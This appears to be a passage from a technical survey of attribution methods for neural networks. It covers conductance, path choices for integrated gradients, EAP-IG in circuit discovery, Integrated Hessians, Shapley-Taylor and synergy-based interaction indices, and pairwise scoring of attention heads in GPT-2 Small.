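Let $H$ compute a hidden layer's activations $z$ from the input $x$, and let $G$ compute the output from $z$, so that the whole network is $F(x) = G(H(x))$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to $x$ and let the hidden layer follow. They define the *conductance* of component $j$ as

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

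with both derivatives taken at the input $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Each term in the sum is the part of input $i$'s IG attribution that flows through component $j$. If we write these terms in a table with a row for each input and a column for each component of the layer, the rows add up to the inputs' IG attributions, the columns to the conductances, and the whole table to $F(x) - F(x')$. Straight-line IG in the hidden layer divides the same total, but it doesn't connect the two layers in this way.

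Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance is a path method on the hidden layer. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the speed at which input $i$ moves along its line. By the chain rule, multiplying each speed by $\partial H_j/\partial x_i$ and adding over the inputs gives the speed of $z_j$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j}\bigl(\eta(\alpha)\bigr)\,\eta_j'(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad \eta(\alpha) = H\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr).$$

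The path $\eta$ consists of the activations that the network computes as the input moves. The proof also made conductance easier to compute. Dhamdhere and colleagues had needed extra gradient operations, and because these were so slow, they limited one experiment to 100 images. The new formula multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation since the previous step, then adds up the results.

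### An example with two hidden neurons

Suppose a single input $x$ feeds two neurons, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, and a downstream neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the hidden activations $(z_1, z_2)$ go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the downstream activation goes from 0 to 1.

On the path the network takes, $z_2$ stays at zero until $x = 1/2$ and then rises twice as fast as $z_1$. The downstream neuron switches on at $x = 2/3$, when the hidden activations are $(2/3, 1/3)$. From there $z_1$ rises by $1/3$ and $z_2$ by $2/3$, which are their conductances. On the straight line, the downstream neuron switches on at $(1/2, 1/2)$, so IG gives each neuron $1/2$.

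No input produces the state $(1/2, 1/2)$, because $z_1$ is $1/2$ only when $x$ is $1/2$, and then $z_2$ is zero. A defender of conductance can object that IG's attributions depend on how the downstream neuron behaves in states that never occur.

A good counterargument in favour of the straight line is that two inputs can lead to the same hidden activations by different routes. Conductance may then divide the credit differently, although everything from the hidden layer upwards is identical. A researcher who wants to know how much one neuron contributes to a neuron in the next layer may want the answer to depend only on the activations that the second neuron receives.

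### Consistency with the inputs

Under straight-line IG, the share of the squaring neuron discussed earlier depends on whether we record its activation before or after squaring. Conductance gives it two thirds in both cases. The squared activation follows the path $(t^2, t)$, on which its share is $\int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt = 2/3$. More generally, replacing an activation by any smooth invertible function of it leaves the conductance unchanged.

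Dhamdhere and colleagues prove no uniqueness theorem in their 2018 paper, and defend the definition as mathematically natural. A short argument shows how far the input attributions determine the hidden ones. Suppose each hidden component has an input of its own, $z_j = H_j(x_j)$. Then $x_j$ affects the output only through $z_j$, and nothing else moves $z_j$, so it is reasonable to require that the two get the same share. IG gives $x_j$ the share

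$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j}\,H_j'(x_j)\,\frac{dx_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

which is exactly the conductance of $z_j$. Anyone who accepts IG for the inputs must therefore accept conductance for the hidden layer, whatever $G$ is. The same reasoning applies to the next layer up, and so on, so each layer's path is determined by the layers below it.

This argument doesn't apply to components that share inputs. In the example with two neurons, the single input gets the whole total of 1 however we divide it between $z_1$ and $z_2$. So we can't use consistency with the input to choose between thirds and halves, and the case for conductance depends on the claim that the path should visit only states the network can produce.

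### Paths that turn back

Conductance can give odd results when a hidden activation reverses direction. Let $z_1 = x$, and let $z_2$ rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to $1/2$, then fall back to 0 as $x$ goes to 1. A few ReLU neurons can compute such a peak. Let the output be $z_1z_2$, which starts and ends at zero. Conductance attributes $1/2$ to $z_1$, the area under the peak, and $-1/2$ to $z_2$, while straight-line IG attributes zero to both.

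Here conductance gives large scores to two components that make no difference at the actual input, since resetting either one to its baseline value of zero would leave the output at zero. It also violates non-decreasing positivity, because $z_1z_2$ never falls on a monotone path between the two hidden states. Theorems that allow only averages over monotone paths therefore exclude conductance as a method for the hidden layer. Conductance also fails Apollo Research's fifth axiom, because it gives $z_2$ a nonzero score even though $z_2$ has the same value in both hidden states.

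### Experiments with conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network that labels ImageNet photographs. Their components were 5,484 filters, each a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, turned them off one at a time, and measured how far the score for the network's predicted label dropped.

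| Score | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Internal influence, an older measure, averages the gradient over the same path but doesn't multiply it by the change in activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that silencing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient, and so favours the method in the first row. When they silenced filters in order of conductance, the label changed after 3.7 filters on average. Silencing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images.

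They also trained small classifiers on the filters that each method ranked highest for a class of images. With five filters, accuracy was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for activation times gradient. With twenty, the gap shrank to four points, at 88 and 84 per cent.

Shrikumar and colleagues found no such advantage in a network that reads handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons furthest from their baseline values, reset them all at once, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was about 256 for conductance and 255 for a single gradient times the change in activation. The default version of DeepLIFT had a mean error of 146 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance with ten steps. They caution that the single gradient may do worse elsewhere, because it fails where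 a network saturates.

Neither study compared conductance with straight-line IG in the hidden layer, so their results help decide whether to integrate at all, but not which of the two paths to use.

### Blending inputs or activations in circuit discovery

Circuit researchers face the same choice when they score edges. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) is attribution patching for a single edge. For the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output between two prompts by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced *EAP-IG*, which averages the gradient over several points between the prompts:

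$$\bigl(z_u^{\text{clean}} - z_u^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}\bigg|_{k}.$$

$L$ is the score, such as "Rome" minus "Paris", and $k$ indexes the $m$ points. The clean prompt is the one under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it.

The original definition of EAP-IG places the points on a straight line between the two inputs. The model runs on blends of the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, and computes every later layer from those blends. *Beyond Patching* describes EAP-IG the same way. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses the method to edit facts in a model, also starts with a line between two inputs. So does *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), but its formula blends the activation on each edge. Blending inputs and blending edge activations are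 different methods, and the name "EAP-IG" alone may refer to either.

Blending inputs doesn't turn EAP-IG into conductance. It averages the gradient along the path that the activations take, but then multiplies by their total change, whereas conductance multiplies each gradient by the change at that step. For the example with two hidden neurons, the methods give four different answers:

| Method | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Sum |
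|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, blending hidden activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| EAP, gradient at the actual values | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The downstream neuron is active only in the last third of the path, so the average gradient for blended inputs is $1/3$ for both neurons. The scores miss a third of the total because $z_2$ changes mostly in that part of the path. Blending the activations of one layer gives ordinary IG for that layer, which is complete. This takes more compute because each layer needs its own set of runs, while one set of runs on blended inputs covers every layer. Completeness matters less for estimating the effects of interventions, so a researcher might reasonably blend inputs to save compute.

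Another variant, EAP-IG-KL, changes only $L$. It replaces the task's score with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from those on the clean prompt.

In language models, blending two sensible prompts produces embeddings that usually correspond to no word. Zhao and colleagues studied why models report high confidence in wrong answers, using a clean prompt that contained the model's wrong answer and a corrupted prompt that contained the right one. They avoided random words because these might add signals that merely reflect strange text. Yet with five integration steps, most of the gradients come from the blended embeddings. The network does compute the activations on this path, but from inputs it never receives in normal use.

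### Paths that depend on the function

One response is to bend the path away from regions where the gradients look unreliable. *Causal Integrated Gradients* describes guided integrated gradients as avoiding regions with large partial derivatives, on the hypothesis that these add noise, and IG² as following the model's gradient. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two further methods that use geodesics, the shortest paths under some curved measure of distance. Manifold IG learns this measure from the data, and Geodesic IG derives it from the model being explained.

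If the path depends on the function, attributions generally stop being linear. For example, a crude adaptive rule might first move the component with the smaller derivative at the baseline. For $F = z_1z_2 + z_1$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $z_2$ moves first and the shares are $(2, 0)$. Subtracting $z_1$ and adding $z_2$ gives $z_1z_2 + z_2$. These two terms have no joint effect, so linearity requires the shares to become $(1, 1)$. But $z_1$ now moves first, and the rule gives $(0, 2)$. Changing terms unrelated to the product has moved the credit for the product from $z_1$ to $z_2$.

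### Sharing credit along a fixed path

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by separating two decisions: which path to take, and how to share the change in $F$ along it. They prove that the path integral is the only acceptable answer to the sharing problem once the path is fixed. For a path $\gamma$, they define the *trace* of component $j$ as

$$h_j(t) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_j'(t),$$

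the rate at which $F$ changes at time $t$ because of $j$'s movement. They require completeness, linearity, and shares that don't depend on the speed of travel. A component whose trace is zero throughout must get zero, and each component's share may depend on $F$ only through its own trace, in a continuous way. The path must be smooth and never stop. Finally, for every trace that some function gives to $j$, there must be a function that gives $j$ the same trace and all other components a trace of zero.

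To prove this, take any $F$, and let $g$ be a function with the same trace for $j$ and zero traces for the others. The others get nothing for $g$, so by completeness $j$ gets the whole change in $g$. That change is $\int_0^1 h_j(t)\,dt$, because only $j$'s trace is nonzero. Since $j$'s share depends only on its trace, it is the same for $F$.

The theorem relies mostly on the requirement about zero traces, which is much stronger than the dummy axiom because it depends only on the chosen path. In the earlier example of $\min(z_1, z_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $z_2$ must get zero if the path is the straight line, whereas the Shapley value, which uses other paths, gives it half. The theorem is therefore for people who already agree that one particular path is the right one to use.

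The uniqueness theorem can also fail to apply to paths that cross themselves. $F$ has only one gradient at the crossing point, which may make it impossible to isolate one component's trace. In that case the path integral still exists, but the proof of its uniqueness fails. Hidden-layer activations can follow such paths, and in ReLU networks their paths also have corners, which the theorem's smoothness condition rules out.

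### Transport paths

To choose the path, Zhang and colleagues use optimal transport, the theory of moving one probability distribution onto another at the least cost. They start with a distribution of random noise and look for a flow that turns it into the distribution of the data. A flow assigns a velocity $v_t(x)$ to every point $x$ at every time $t$. Among all flows that do the job, they choose the one with the least kinetic action,

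$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert v_t(x_t)\rVert^2\bigr]\,dt,$$

where $x_t$ is a point that the flow carries along. The path for an input is the route by which the flow reaches it. The classifier has no say in the choice of route, so linearity survives.

The ideal flow moves every point in a straight line at constant speed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in this case their method is IG with a separate baseline for each input. Optimal transport chooses the baseline by pairing each input with a point of the noise distribution. In one dimension it pairs equal percentiles, so a value at the 90th percentile of the data gets the 90th percentile of the noise as its baseline. Such a baseline no longer represents the absence of a feature in any ordinary sense.

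In practice nobody can compute this flow exactly for images, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with Rectified Flow, a generative model that learns the velocities from examples. They run the flow backwards from an image to find its baseline, run it forwards again, and add up the gradient times the movement at each of 50 steps. The sum of the shares differs from the total by about 5 per cent with 50 steps and by 1.3 per cent with 200.

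The method was tested on image classifiers by deleting pixels in order of their attribution scores and recording how the class score fell. A lower average class score means a better ranking. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, deletion to black gave 0.46 for the transport path, 0.67 for IG and 0.44 for the path of a diffusion model, another kind of image generator. On photographs of faces the differences were very small, with 0.184 for transport and 0.188 for IG. Results varied between images by far more than any of these gaps.

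A further test on part of CIFAR-10 separates the effect of the baseline from that of the path by including straight-line IG from the baseline the flow found. The insertion test restores pixels instead of deleting them, so higher values are better.

| Method | Deletion to black | Deletion by blurring | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, usual baseline | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Flow's path | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
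| IG, flow's baseline | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from changing the baseline. The flow's curved path is slightly worse than the straight line on both deletion tests and only 0.002 better on insertion. These results don't support the idea that a learned path improves on a straight one between the same endpoints. They are weak evidence about curved paths in general, though, because the flow's paths on CIFAR-10 were only about 2 per cent longer than straight lines.

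### Dependence between features

*Causal Integrated Gradients* takes account of the data in another way. It evaluates the gradient only at points on the straight line, and changes how the credit at each point is shared. The method needs a causal graph of the input features, without cycles. It assumes that each feature is a function of its direct causes plus a residual, and it trains a surrogate model $s_j$ to predict each feature $x_j$ from its causes. The share of feature $i$ is then

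$$R_i = \int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dr_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha + \sum_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of $x_i$ and the sum runs over the features that $x_i$ directly causes. The first term is the feature's direct effect, and the sum is its effect through other features.

For example, let $F = x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1, and suppose the surrogate predicts $x_2$ as $0.8x_1$. IG attributes the whole change to $x_2$. The causal method attributes 0.8 to $x_1$ and the remaining 0.2 to $x_2$. This violates the dummy axiom, because $F$ doesn't depend on $x_1$, but the violation is deliberate because the method is meant to find causes further upstream.

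The experiments suit that purpose. On synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features and a known causal model, the method ranked the features that had no causes of their own in almost exactly the order of their true effects. It took minutes, while causal versions of the Shapley value took hours. On simulated cells with more than 2,300 genes, it was the best of the methods tested at finding the genes that drove the simulation. The last dataset came from real blood cells, some treated with interferon, a signal that triggers immune defences. On a statistical score, the method was two to three times as good as IG at ranking responsive regulatory genes above other genes, but IG was better at finding the genes whose own activity had changed.

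All these tests measure success against the process that generated the data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* states that its method is "true to the data rather than to the model" and is not meant for debugging a model's peculiarities. Circuit researchers want attributions that are true to the model, because the model is what they study.

The method also fits hidden layers poorly. Neurons in the same layer don't cause each other, and their activations are correlated because they share inputs from earlier layers. If these common causes are missing from the graph, the method wrongly counts their influence as part of each feature's direct effect. There are real causal links between layers, but the network's weights give that dependence exactly, so no surrogate is needed.

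### Errors from a second model

A learned path makes the explanation of one model depend on another. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection and write that attributions may reflect the generator's biases along with the classifier's behaviour. If the generator has learned a spurious correlation, its path may change two features together even though the classifier treats them separately.

They prove that if the flow's learned velocities are within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal ones, each attribution share is off by at most $C\varepsilon$. However, $C$ contains the factor $e^{L}$, where $L$ limits how quickly the velocity can change from one point to the next. At $L = 5$ this factor is about 150. For real images, nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because the ideal flow is unknown.

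They measured the problem more directly by training the same flow three times from different random seeds and comparing the resulting attributions. The feature rankings had an average correlation of only 0.66, although the classifier and images were the same. A second round of training, which straightens the flow's paths, raised the correlation to 0.88, but the main comparisons with other methods used flows from the first round.

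The surrogate in *Causal Integrated Gradients* carries a similar risk. Its results got worse when the researchers removed or reversed edges in the causal graph, though adding false edges did little harm.

Conductance needs no second model because the network under study computes the hidden path. Its weak point is the straight line between the inputs. One could replace that line with a generated path and still have the network compute the hidden activations, so that the generator could introduce errors only through its choice of inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested their paths only on pixels. For language, they suggest a flow between embeddings but have not yet tried it.

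## The case for measuring joint effects with second derivatives

All the methods so far give each component one number. IG gives each component $1/2$ for AND, for OR, and for the average $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, even though the components don't affect each other's influence in the average. Changing the path doesn't help, because the path only affects how components share the credit for a joint effect. Some researchers therefore want a table of scores instead of a list, with an entry for every pair of components and separate axioms for these entries.

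In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) use XOR to illustrate the problem. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and a smooth version is $F = z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2$. If both components go from 0 to 1, $F$ is 0 at both ends and IG gives each component zero, as it would if neither had changed. But changing either component alone would raise $F$ to 1, and these effects cancel when both change.

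The obvious quantity to use is the mixed derivative $\partial^2F/\partial z_1\partial z_2$, which measures how the sensitivity to one component changes as the other moves. Its integral over the unit square is the *mixed difference*,

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0).$$

This is 1 for AND, $-1$ for OR, $-2$ for XOR and 0 for the average.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues start from the fact that IG's share for component $i$ is itself a function of the actual values $z$. They apply IG to this function to find out how much component $j$ contributes to $i$'s share:

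$$\Gamma_{ij} = \mathrm{IG}_j\bigl(\mathrm{IG}_i(F)\bigr).$$

They call the method *Integrated Hessians*, after the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. For two different components, the definition works out to

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (z_i - b_i)(z_j - b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial z_i\partial z_j}\bigl(b + \alpha\beta(z-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The outer IG moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way from the baseline to $z$, and the inner one moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to that point, so the derivative is taken at $\alpha\beta$. The entry $\Gamma_{ii}$, called the self term, has the same form plus a term with the first derivative:

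$$(z_i - b_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\bigl(b + \alpha\beta(z-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Each pair appears in the table twice, as $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$, and the two entries are equal if the second derivatives are continuous. Their sum is the pair's joint term.

For AND, $\mathrm{IG}_1 = z_1z_2/2$. This is also a product, so the second application of IG splits it equally and every entry in the table is $1/4$. Each self term is therefore $1/4$, and the joint term, which adds the two off-diagonal entries, is $1/2$. For OR, $\mathrm{IG}_1 = z_1 - z_1z_2/2$. The second application gives all of $z_1$ to component 1 and splits the product equally, so the self terms are $3/4$ each and the joint term is $-1/2$. For XOR, the self terms are $1/2$ each and the joint term is $-1$. The tables for the three functions therefore differ from one another and from the table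 for the average, whose joint term is zero.

Janizek and colleagues also applied the method to two language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Given the sentence "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT, a transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, while a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint term, while the simpler network had mostly negative joint terms, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". They also found that negative adjectives describing the same noun have positive joint terms with each other. This is like OR with the sign reversed, because one negative adjective is almost enough to make the review negative and each further one lowers the score by less.

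### Do the axioms single it out?

Janizek and colleagues prove that Integrated Hessians satisfies versions of IG's axioms for tables:

- *Interaction completeness*: all the entries add up to $F(z) - F(b)$.
- *Self completeness*: if a component has no joint terms, its self term is its IG share.
- *Interaction sensitivity*: if only two components differ from the baseline, their self terms and joint term account for the whole change, and all other entries are zero.
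- *Linearity* and *implementation invariance* apply to each entry as they did to shares.
- *Symmetry*: the order of a pair doesn't matter, and two interchangeable components with equal values have equal joint terms with any third component.

They don't prove that it is the only method that satisfies the axioms, and there are others. For any number $c$, multiplying every $\Gamma_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ by $c$ and adjusting the self terms so that each row still adds up to the component's IG share gives a new table that satisfies every axiom on the list. With $c = 0$, the table has no joint terms for any function, so the axioms don't require a method to detect joint effects. With $c = 2$, the two self terms and the joint term become 0, 0 and 1 for AND, and 1, 1 and $-1$ for OR.

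The empirical case for the method is stronger. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on ten independent inputs whose label was a sum of 20 pairwise effects. They removed the effects that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error rose. For effects of the form $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$, the error rose faster with Integrated Hessians than with any other method except a sampled version of an index based on the Shapley value, which takes far more computation. This test checks the ranking of pairs, which is the same for any positive $c$.

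### Networks with zero second derivatives

A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks. Suppose $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ and both components go from 0 to 1. This neuron is an AND gate for inputs of 0 or 1, but the formula gives a joint term of zero and self terms of only 0.15 each. The scores therefore miss more than two thirds of the total change in $F$, which is 1.

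After training, Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation that bends more sharply for larger values of a parameter $\kappa$. The second derivative of softplus is a bump around zero with area 1 that narrows as $\kappa$ grows. Softplus spreads the bend over a wide enough region that the integral includes it. In the limit of large $\kappa$, the example has a joint term of 0.35 and self terms of 0.33, which add up to 1.

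A sharper bend needs more computation. For a single softplus neuron with $d$ inputs, Janizek and colleagues prove that on the order of $d\kappa^2/\varepsilon$ integration points are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$, so doubling $\kappa$ quadruples this bound. In practice they needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50. The scores describe the smoothed network, but Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that smoothing changes the outputs and first-order attributions very little. Networks that use GELU don't need this smoothing because GELU is already smooth.

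For one neuron, the table turns out to contain little that the first-order quantities don't. If $F = g(w\cdot z + c)$ for a smooth function $g$, the mixed derivative is $w_iw_jg''$, and every joint entry has the form

$$\Gamma_{ij} = K\,w_i(z_i - b_i)\,w_j(z_j - b_j),$$

where $K$ is the same for all pairs. A researcher who knows how much each component changes the weighted sum needs only one more number per neuron. For a smoothed ReLU, $K$ is never negative, so two components that push the sum the same way always have a positive or zero joint term. Measuring pairs separately is more informative when several layers lie between the components, or when a layer multiplies activations, as attention does.

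### The Shapley-Taylor index and the self terms of AND

The main objection to Integrated Hessians is that it assigns half of the total attribution for AND to the self terms. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the effect of component $i$ after subtracting its interactions with the others. Under that interpretation, both self terms should be zero, because neither component of AND has any effect while the other is off.

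*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives a method without this problem. The index treats each component as either on or off. When it scores groups no larger than pairs, a single component's score is the change in $F$ when that component alone is switched on. A pair's score is its mixed difference averaged over all orders of the components, computed for each order with the components that come before both members already switched on.

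| Method | AND: self, self, joint | OR: self, self, joint |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4, 3/4, −1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, −1 |

The factor of two arises because the methods weight the mixed derivative differently along the diagonal. Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the on-off function with its *multilinear extension*, the expected output when each component is on with a given probability. They show that a pair's score is the integral of the extension's mixed derivative with weight $2(1-t)$, which integrates to 1. The joint term in Integrated Hessians can also be written as a single integral, but its weight, $-2u\ln u$, integrates to $1/2$. AND and OR are their own multilinear extensions and have constant mixed derivatives, so Integrated Hessians puts half of the joint effect in the joint term. The other half goes into the self terms, raising them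 for AND and lowering them for OR.

A defender can interpret the self terms as measuring how much of a component's IG share comes from its own movement. Under this interpretation, it is reasonable that $z_1$ accounts for half of its own share for AND. This quantity is meaningful, but it differs from the effect of $z_1$ without $z_2$.

Unlike Integrated Hessians, the Shapley-Taylor index has a uniqueness theorem. Four of its axioms are linearity, dummy, symmetry and completeness, as for the Shapley value. The fifth, *interaction distribution*, concerns products, which are nonzero only when all of their components are on. Under this axiom, a smaller group within a product gets no credit for it unless the group is of the largest size being scored. If that size is two, single components get nothing for the product $z_1z_2z_3$. The three pairs get $1/3$ each by completeness and symmetry, and groups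 with any other component get zero by dummy. Every on-off function is a sum of multiples of such products, so linearity fixes the scores for all functions.

### Synergy functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this idea to continuous variables in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. Let $z_T$ be the point at which the components in a group $T$ have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. The *synergy function* of a group $S$ is

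$$\phi_S(z) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(z_T).$$

In combinatorics, this alternating sum is called the Möbius transform. For one component, it is the change in $F$ when that component moves alone, and for a pair, it is the mixed difference. For larger groups, it is the part of the change that no smaller group accounts for. With $F = z_1^2 + \sin z_2 + z_1z_2^2$ and a baseline of zero, the synergy function is $z_1^2$ for $z_1$, $\sin z_2$ for $z_2$, and $z_1z_2^2$ for the pair.

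Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only method of scoring groups of all sizes that satisfies four axioms. The first is completeness. The second, *null feature*, requires a score of zero for any group that contains a component on which $F$ doesn't depend. The third is a weak form of linearity, under which adding a function to $F$ doesn't change a group's score if the group's score for that function is zero. The fourth, the *baseline test*, requires a score of zero for a group if $F$ stays constant when only the group's members move and all other components stay at the baseline.

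The proof builds up the scores from small groups to large ones:

1. Let $F_S$ be $F$ with every component outside $S$ held at the baseline. The difference $F - F_S$ is zero when only the members of $S$ move, so it passes the baseline test and gives $S$ a score of zero. The group $S$ therefore has the same score for $F$ as for $F_S$.
2. If $S$ is a single component, $F_S$ depends on nothing else. Null feature gives every other group zero, and completeness gives $S$ the whole change in $F_S$.
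3. If $S$ is a pair, step 2 has already fixed the scores of its two members, so completeness fixes what remains for the pair. The same argument then works for groups of three, and so on.

The theorem needs neither a symmetry axiom nor derivatives, so it covers ReLU networks without smoothing. It also weakens the case for second derivatives, because four evaluations of the network are enough to find the joint effect of a pair.

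What counts as a joint effect still depends on the baseline. If the baseline is $(1,1)$ and the input is $(0,0)$, turning off either component alone lowers AND by 1, so each component scores $-1$ and the pair scores $+1$. AND is a pure joint effect only if both components are off at the baseline.

### Effects of three or more components

A network with $n$ components has $2^n$ synergy functions, far too many to report. If the table stops at pairs, it has to assign the effects of larger groups to the pairs and single components, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine how. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *augmented* Integrated Hessians gives every single component and every pair its exact synergy, then applies Integrated Hessians to the rest of $F$:

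$$\mathrm{IH}^*_T(F) = \phi_T(F) + \mathrm{IH}_T\Bigl(F - \sum_{|S|\le2}\phi_S(F)\Bigr).$$

Here $T$ is a single component or a pair of components, and $\mathrm{IH}_T$ is the self term if $T$ is a single component and the joint term if $T$ is a pair. The augmented method agrees with the Shapley-Taylor index on AND and OR.

In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object that the Shapley-Taylor index favours the largest groups it scores, and they find its interaction distribution axiom less natural than the usual four. They confirm that those four alone don't fix a unique method once pairs are scored. They replace interaction distribution with *faithfulness*, which means that the sum of the scores of all the groups contained in a set $S$ of active components should predict the output with $S$ on and everything else off. Their index minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors over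 all sets $S$, and they prove that only one such index also satisfies the usual four axioms.

An older alternative, the Shapley interaction index, isn't complete. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) characterises it by linearity, dummy, symmetry and a recursive axiom, which derives the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones. For $z_1z_2z_3$, as all values go from 0 to 1, the index gives each component $1/3$ and each pair $1/2$. These scores already add up to 2.5 instead of 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that for a majority vote of three components, the index gives every pair a score of zero, although any two of them decide the result.

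The complete methods also disagree about $z_1z_2z_3$:

| Method | Each component | Each pair | Predicted output with two components on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Integrated Hessians, original or augmented | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

The true output with two components on is zero, so Faith-Shap comes closest. But it gives each component a negative score for a function that none of them ever lowers, which is awkward for anyone who accepted non-decreasing positivity for single shares. Researchers who want to predict the results of many ablations still have a good reason to use Faith-Shap. Those who want each score to describe an effect of its own group may prefer the Shapley-Taylor index.

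Both of these indices use only the baseline and actual values of each component, so they ignore exponents. Integrated Hessians accounts for exponents because IG does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose *Sum of Powers*, which also accounts for exponents but gives nothing to single components for joint effects of three or more components. For $z_1^2z_2z_3$, it gives $3/8$ to each pair that contains $z_1$ and $1/4$ to the other pair.

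### Applying the operator more than twice

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, treat IG as a set of operators. The operator $A_i$ turns a function $F$ into another function, the share of component $i$. Applying two operators gives $A_iA_jF$, which equals $\Gamma_{ij}$, and applying three gives scores for triples. The operators commute, and summing the scores over one index gives the scores of the next lower order.

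They tested this on slightly noisy data from a known function of eight inputs. The function was a weighted sum of two single inputs, one product of two inputs and two products of three. They fitted a statistical model to 500 samples, and its second-order and third-order scores recovered this pattern of joint effects. This is a small test with a smooth model and doesn't show how well the method works on a deep network.

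IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so $A_i$ multiplies the product by $i$'s fraction of the factors. Applying $k$ operators is like drawing $k$ factors at random, with replacement, and crediting the group of components drawn. For AND, two draws pick the same component half of the time, which is why half of the total lands in the self terms. This excess falls to a quarter of the total with three draws and to about 0.2 per cent with ten. As $k$ grows, the scores for any product of powers approach its synergy function, but the number of entries grows as $d^k$ for $d$ components.

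### Pairs of attention heads

Most of this work scores pairs of inputs. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of components inside GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" instead of "John". They took ten attention heads whose roles earlier research had identified, and ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of these heads left alone or replaced by their average output. They repeated this with five sets of prompts.

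For each pair, they computed the mixed difference in every context, meaning every combination of the other eight heads. They call its largest positive value *synergy* and the size of its most negative value *redundancy*. A pair that acts as AND in one context and as OR in another can therefore score highly on both.

| Roles of the two heads | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
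| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Name mover and name mover | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition and S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

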